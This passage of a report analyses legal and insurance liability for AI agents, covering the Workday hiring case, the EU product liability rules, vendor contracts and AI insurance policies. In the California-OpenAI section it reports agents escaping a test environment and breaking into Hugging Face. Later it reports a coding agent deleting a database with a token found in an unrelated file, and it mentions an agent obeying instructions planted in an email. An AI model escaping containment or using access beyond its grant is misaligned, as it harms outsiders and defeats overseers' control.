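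Chang takes the common-law meaning of agency from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the law. The employer and the vendor must both agree that the vendor will act on the employer's behalf, and the vendor must do so subject to the employer's control. Control is difficult to establish because the employer can't see or direct the rules inside the software. Chang answers that the employer needs only a right of control, even one it rarely uses, such as the right to switch off a feature, check the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract.

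The argument is also most open to attack here. A customer can do all those things with a spreadsheet too, so they can't explain why Workday might be a legal agent when the spreadsheet's maker isn't. Lin's 2024 ruling makes the problem worse, because Lin noted that Workday's customers weren't alleged to have tight control over it and treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable. The ruling relies on appeals court cases about employers that delegated their functions to outsiders, and never cites the Restatement or the 1992 decision. Chang's account is therefore a new justification for the ruling, and a higher court that took the Restatement seriously might find that the vendor was an independent supplier.

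Chang can reply that some courts require only minimal control for an agency relationship, and that a spreadsheet's maker doesn't choose employees on anyone's behalf. That's a fair answer, but it makes vendor liability depend mostly on delegation rather than control. The wording of the statute and the older delegation cases seem a safer basis for that liability than Chang's theory of control.

Chang's test also helps Workday argue that thousands of applicants can't sue together. When software only recommends candidates, Chang would treat the vendor as a legal agent if recruiters almost always follow its advice, but not if they treat it as one factor among several. If 98% of recruiters at one company follow the software and half at another ignore it, the same vendor could be an agent of the first company but not the second. In certifying the collective, Lin instead focused on whether the recommendations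 themselves disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave them.

Chang finds further support in the agreement between Lin's ruling, the plaintiffs' latest complaint and California's 2025 regulations, and calls their drafters independent. But the complaint and the regulations both came after the ruling, and the plaintiffs had good reason to copy reasoning that had already worked. The regulations matter mainly because they're law. They define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Together with the state supreme court's decision on agents, they give applicants a firmer basis for suing a vendor in California than federal law does.

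*Loper Bright* may be a greater threat to another part of the case. HR Dive reported that Workday used it to argue that the age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, citing the two appeals courts that had reached that conclusion. Lin replied that the earlier decision supporting such claims hadn't depended on deference to a federal agency. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with the other two courts, the 15,000 applicants will lose their federal age claim even if Workday was the employers' legal agent.

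In January 2026, applicants used a different law to sue another hiring software company, Eightfold. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights to see and dispute certain reports about them. If it covers AI scores, an applicant could learn what a vendor told an employer without first proving discrimination.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue the maker of faulty software, but only for certain losses. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

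Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on the vendor's own servers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The vendor of an AI agent would normally be its manufacturer, and a model provider could be liable as the maker of a defective component. A deployer could also count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the agent and presented it as its own product. A retailer that calls a vendor's agent "our assistant" should therefore check how its website identifies the agent's maker.

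Suppose a vendor's agent controls the heating in people's homes, and an update causes it to leave a heater on all night. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the new rules, that defense fails if the manufacturer controlled the update that caused the defect, or if the defect arose because the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. If the agent was on the market before the deadline, its vendor may argue that the old rules still apply. The claimant could reply that the update changed the agent enough to make it a new product.

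The rules on evidence could help people who can't inspect the agent. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage.

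A manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI vendors are likely to try this defense, since even developers can't fully predict what a model will do. The defense should be weaker for a familiar problem, such as an agent that follows instructions planted in an email.

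The directive's main limitation is the kind of loss it covers:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A faulty heating agent causes a fire that injures a customer | Yes |
| The fire destroys the customer's sofa | Yes |
| An agent deletes a customer's family photos | Yes |
| An agent wrongly refuses a customer's €500 refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Hiring software rejects an applicant because of age | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
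| An agent overpays refunds with a retailer's money | No, because only individuals can claim |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No, for the same reason, and because the data is used for work |

Most of the harm a customer-service or hiring agent is likely to cause therefore falls outside the directive. PocketOS, the company that lost its database to a coding agent, couldn't have used the directive. Nor could Mobley, although the disclosure rules address exactly the problem he faced. A European applicant would rely on discrimination law, which can require an employer to justify its decision once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination.

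When the directive does apply, the vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. But each member state has to write the directive into national law, also by December 9. A directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another directly, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules. Anyone planning a claim should first check whether the relevant country's new law is in force.

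The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover some of the remaining harm. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including some for discrimination, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI and letting courts presume a causal link in certain situations. Businesses argued that it would add another layer of rules to the EU AI Act and the new product liability regime. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims for financial loss and discrimination still depend mainly on national law and older EU rules.

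### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also be sued over an agent that no customer has deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

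Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the community. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

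The case could show whether a developer is legally responsible to outsiders for what its agents do, but it won't settle how developers and deployers should divide responsibility, because OpenAI was running these agents itself. It also doesn't seek compensation for Hugging Face's losses. Bonta can demand more information than a rejected job applicant or a retailer can, but he too complains about what he received. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

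## Recovering losses from the vendor or an insurer

A deployer that has compensated a customer for an agent's mistake can try to recover the money from its vendor or an insurer. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that a loft bed rated for 200 pounds can hold 400. The bed collapses, and the retailer pays the injured customer $300,000. The retailer's contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $100,000.

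The retailer can prove from the chat what the agent said, but not why it gave the wrong limit.

### Four claims against the vendor

| Claim | What the retailer has to prove | Evidence it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach of warranty** | The vendor made a promise about the agent, the agent fell short of it, and this caused the loss | Which version was running, and whether the fault lay in the vendor's part of the system |
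| **Indemnity** | The vendor promised to cover this kind of claim, and the retailer followed the procedure for claiming | Little, unless the indemnity depends on the cause of the mistake |
| **Misrepresentation** | The vendor made a false statement that led the retailer to sign the contract | The vendor's test results, and what its staff knew at the time |
| **Contribution** | The vendor is also legally responsible for the customer's injury | Whether the vendor built, tested or updated the agent carelessly |

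A warranty about results is easier to enforce than one about the vendor's methods. If the vendor promised that the agent would take weight limits only from the retailer's catalog, the retailer could prove a breach by comparing the chat with the catalog. To prove that the vendor broke a promise to test every update, the retailer would need the test records. Many vendors promise neither. Clifford Chance notes that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and often tell customers not to rely on its output. A British court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, though this protection may not apply to an international contract.

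An indemnity can suit the retailer better, because it can cover a customer's claim whatever caused the mistake. Standard indemnities rarely cover an agent's actions, so the insurance broker EPIC advises buyers in *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026) to ask for one that does. The contract usually requires the retailer to notify the vendor promptly and let it control the defense. A retailer that settles with the customer before telling the vendor may lose the indemnity.

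To claim misrepresentation, the retailer needs a specific false statement of fact, such as "we test every update against safety questions." "The most trusted agent in retail" is only sales talk. To prove fraud in the United States, the retailer would generally have to show that the vendor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. English law is more helpful to a customer that can't see the vendor's records, because once the retailer proves that the statement was false, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 generally requires the vendor to show that it had reasonable grounds to believe it. Contracts often say that the customer relied only on the written agreement, which can defeat a misrepresentation claim. But a liability cap generally doesn't protect a vendor from liability for its own fraud.

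The retailer can seek contribution without a promise from the vendor, by arguing that both companies are liable for the injury and asking a court to divide the cost. If the court found the vendor 70% responsible, the vendor's share would be $210,000, unless the contract's cap also applied to contribution. Contribution, like a customer's own negligence claim against a vendor, works better for an injury than for a refused refund. In many US states, a retailer that settles with the customer can seek contribution only if the settlement also releases the vendor from the customer's claim.

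The retailer can demand the vendor's records in a lawsuit, but the suit may cost more than it recovers. If lawyers and experts cost $80,000 and the cap limits the award to $100,000, the retailer recovers at most $20,000 of a $300,000 loss after expenses. As soon as it learns of the injury, it should at least ask the vendor in writing to preserve the logs and change records.

### How a cap affects the vendor's care

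A low cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the loss. Suppose a larger deployer faces a 5% chance each year of a $10 million loss from its agent. The vendor could reduce the chance to 1% by spending $200,000 a year on more thorough testing of updates. The testing would prevent an average of $400,000 in losses a year (4% of $10 million), so it is worth the cost.

If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $500,000, however, the testing saves the vendor only 4% of $500,000, or $20,000. The vendor would lose $180,000 a year by testing. The cap would have to reach $5 million before the testing paid for itself, and higher still if the deployer couldn't always prove its claim:

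| Vendor's maximum liability | Yearly saving from testing | Saving if the deployer can prove only half its claims |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $5 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The deployer could offer the vendor an extra $200,000 to do the testing, but couldn't see whether the vendor had done it. Ten years without a loss would be only weak evidence of testing, because a vendor that skipped it would still have a 60% chance of that record, compared with 90% for a vendor that tested.

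Economists call this problem hidden action. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that additional information about the hidden effort, even if imperfect, can improve a contract. A deployer therefore has a reason to tie some payments to monthly test records and notices of changes, and not only to losses, which may never happen.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed placing losses on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. By this rule, if the deployer would have to spend $600,000 on human reviewers to prevent losses that the vendor could prevent for $200,000, the vendor should bear them.

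But often both companies can take useful precautions. Suppose the deployer could spend $20,000 a year checking a sample of the agent's answers, which would reduce the chance of the loss by another half a percentage point, whatever the vendor did. The checks would prevent an average of $50,000 in losses a year. If the vendor paid for every loss, the deployer would save nothing by checking. The deployer has to bear at least $4 million of the loss before its checks pay for themselves, and the vendor has to bear at least $5 million before its own precautions do. Capping the vendor's liability at $5.5 million would leave the deployer to bear $4.5 million, so both companies would have a reason to take care.

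If the checks cost $30,000, they would still be worthwhile, but no liability cap would give both parties enough incentive. The deployer would have to bear $6 million and the vendor $5 million, but the whole loss is only $10 million. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross, 1985) analyzes this kind of conflict. Because the deployer can document its checks, a contract can avoid the conflict here. The vendor could agree to pay the full $10 million only if the deployer had done the checks.

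A high cap also helps little if the vendor can't pay. A startup with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the testing saves it at most $40,000, whatever the cap. Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Requiring the startup to buy insurance would help pay victims, but it would encourage testing only if the insurer could tell whether the startup tested. For $5.5 million of coverage, the average yearly payout would be $275,000 without the testing and $55,000 with it. If the insurer passed on the difference, the startup would save $220,000 a year in premiums in return for $200,000 of testing.

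### What the example leaves out

Vendors rarely have only one customer. If the same testing protected ten customers, each with the same risk and a $500,000 cap, it would save the vendor $200,000 and pay for itself. But the vendor would still consider only a twentieth of its customers' losses, so it would reject a $1 million safeguard that saved them $4 million.

Reputation can also make up for a low cap. If a $10 million failure would cost the vendor another $4.5 million in future profits, the vendor would have enough reason to test even with a $500,000 cap. Repeat business has the same effect, but a single customer who pays $500,000 a year may not be worth that much in profit. Reputation works best when other customers can tell who was at fault. If only the vendor holds the records that show what caused the failure, it can blame the deployer's settings, and potential customers may not know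 whom to believe.

Vendors would charge more for accepting more liability. With liability capped at $500,000 and no extra testing, the vendor's expected payments are $25,000 a year. With a $5.5 million cap, the vendor would spend $200,000 on testing and expect to pay $55,000, so it would need to raise its price by about $230,000. But the deployer's own expected losses would fall by $430,000, leaving it $200,000 better off after paying the higher price. A deployer with a small possible loss would be right to refuse the same offer. Vendors also have to worry that customers with the riskiest uses will be the most eager to buy a higher cap.

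That concern supports vendors' usual argument that deployers control how the agent is used, but the argument is weak when the vendor's own update causes the loss. The vendor could make the $5.5 million cap apply only while the deployer keeps the agent within agreed limits.

### When existing insurance pays

Three common kinds of business insurance might cover an agent's mistakes. General liability insurance pays when a business is legally responsible for an injury, property damage, or certain other harms such as libel. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in the services a company sells. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and some interruptions to computer systems.

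Most of these policies were silent about AI until recently, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*, so insurers absorbed AI-related losses that nothing in the policies excluded. The broker Gallagher reported in November 2026 that most policies still neither explicitly cover nor exclude them. Without an AI exclusion, the likely results for the retailer are:

| Event | General liability | Cyber |
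|---|---|---|
| **The agent's wrong advice leads to an injury** | Usually pays | Usually doesn't |
| **A thief uses the agent's token to copy customer data** | Usually doesn't | Usually pays |
| **The agent overpays refunds with its normal access** | Doesn't, since nobody else has a claim | Uncertain, since nobody broke in |
| **The agent deletes the retailer's database** | Usually doesn't | Depends on whether the policy covers accidental failures |

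Professional liability insurance would rarely help the retailer. Honigman points out that technology E&O policies are for companies that supply technology, and the retailer only uses it. An accounting firm whose agent made a mistake in a tax return would have a better case under its professional liability policy. But that policy might exclude reliance on outside AI tools, and Ropes & Gray notes that many older policies were written on the assumption that a human made the decision.

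Most cyber policies pay only if there was a security event, such as unauthorized access. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), this is a problem when an agent causes a loss through access the company deliberately gave it. The insurer QBE says its cyber policies cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses that occur when an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision.

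The PocketOS deletion, which Salangsang (2026) discusses in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, falls between these cases. No outsider broke in, but the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. A company in that position could argue that the agent's access was unauthorized, and its insurer could reply that a company cannot be hacked by its own software.

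Insurance also may not cover money the retailer already owed. If the agent wrongly refuses 400 refunds, a liability insurer might pay for lawyers but not for the refunds, because the retailer would have owed those even if the agent had worked correctly.

### The new AI exclusions

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47 (reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025), removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, which would include almost any agent built on a language model.

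With that exclusion in its policy, the retailer would probably have no general liability coverage for the loft bed injury. It would fare better with CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), which removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third form, CG 35 08, applies to products and completed operations coverage. None of the three makes much difference to a wrongly refused refund, which isn't bodily injury or property damage.

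The words "arising out of" are likely to cause disputes. If an employee repeated the agent's mistake about the bed to a customer by phone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the retailer could argue that it arose from the employee's carelessness. Many US courts read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favor. As of July 2026 there was no leading case on the new exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

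The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and two kinds of management liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text, which excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. The excluded claims include those over "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot" and those alleging that a company had inadequate AI policies or training. The definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, so an insurer might apply the exclusion to a fraud score as well as to an agent. The insurer Hamilton has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

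It is unclear how many businesses have these exclusions in their policies. S&P Global reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, but insurers that get permission don't have to use it. Honigman writes that several major insurers have adopted the ISO forms or similar language. In July, a vice president at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A deployer should read its renewal documents, because an insurer can add an exclusion at renewal even if the deployer's business hasn't changed.

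Verisk argues that exclusions help insurers stay in the market, because an insurer that can't exclude an unfamiliar risk may refuse to cover the customer at all. Executives at the broker Marsh object that AI is becoming part of ordinary business and that insurers won't be able to separate it from other causes of a loss, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Both arguments are reasonable, and both companies have a commercial interest. A retailer whose agent handles every customer inquiry could find that an AI exclusion removes much of the coverage it thought it was buying.

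### Policies written for AI

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI:

| Seller or product | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Armilla** | Claims from model errors, harmful output and agents' wrong decisions or misuse of tools | Up to $25 million per organization; includes an assessment of the AI system |
| **Vanguard AI (Chaucer and Armilla)** | Cyber and technology losses in one policy, AI losses without a cyber event in another | $25 million or more for AI and $10 million for cyber |
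| **Munich Re aiSure** | Failure of an AI system to perform as promised | For AI developers and companies that use internal AI systems |
| **Testudo** | Lawsuits over generative AI, including copyright and bodily injury claims | For medium-sized and large companies; covers claims made during the policy period |
| **AIUC** | Harm caused by AI agents | Linked to AIUC-1 audits, with prices that reflect how safe the agent is |

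Armilla, which sells its policies through the Lloyd's of London market, raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla AI (2026) calls the policy "all risks", but its announcement lists no exclusions or deductibles, so a buyer would need to read the policy to check for them. The coverage for model errors applies to other people's financial losses, so it might pay a customer who sued over the agent's bad advice but not reimburse the retailer for its own mistaken $2,000 refund.

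Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes two insurers agreeing in advance how to divide losses between cyber and AI coverage, to try to prevent each from blaming the other's policy. This could be valuable to a deployer that can't inspect its agent and so may never learn whether a loss came from an attacker's hidden instructions or an ordinary error.

According to Fortune (2025), AIUC charges less to insure safer agents, much like the insurer in the cap example. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to put an AIUC-1-backed policy into effect. A business that uses ElevenLabs' voice agents should ask whether the policy covers it too.

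Insurance can make a vendor's promise to cover a customer's losses more valuable, but the policy may not cover those losses. Honigman warns that a certificate of insurance doesn't show whether the policy excludes AI claims. A customer named as an additional insured on the vendor's policy still isn't covered for losses the policy excludes. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies also often exclude liability that a company took on only by contract, according to Armilla AI, which has a commercial interest in filling that gap. A vendor that agreed to a generous indemnity might therefore have no insurance for it.

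The deployer should also check how many customers share the vendor's insurance limit. If one faulty update caused losses of $1 million each at 50 customers, a $25 million policy would cover half of the total. If the retailer's own insurer pays instead, it can usually seek repayment from the vendor in the retailer's place, but the contract's liability cap will normally apply to the insurer too.

### Few claims and little data

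Many accounts of this market draw on *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo. It argues that ordinary insurance leaves deployers exposed to losses from invented answers, biased decisions and similar failures. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports the study's finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and have totaled more than 700 since 2020. Testudo sells insurance for such lawsuits, and the percentage is large partly because there were so few in 2021. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, so the total is a poor measure of how often a deployer's customers sue.

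A separate Gallagher survey comes closer to measuring insured losses. A fifth of the insurance professionals surveyed said their customers had suffered losses or made claims because of AI-related risks. Of that group, just over half said insurance had covered the losses in full, 44% said in part, and 3% said not at all. Honigman reports that only about half of the losses were fully covered, which is close but omits how many were partly covered. The percentages are shares of respondents, not claims, and the "AI-related" losses could include fraud committed with AI.

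These answers suggest that ordinary policies have paid for some AI-related losses. No insurer appears to have publicly reported a payout under a specialized AI policy, though insurers often keep claims confidential. In October 2026, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date." *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appeared.

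Insurers have trouble setting prices with so little data. They also often can't see which models their customers use or how customers govern those models, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. And because so many agents depend on the same few models, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Armilla offers limits of $25 million today. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shared incident data and developed common standards.
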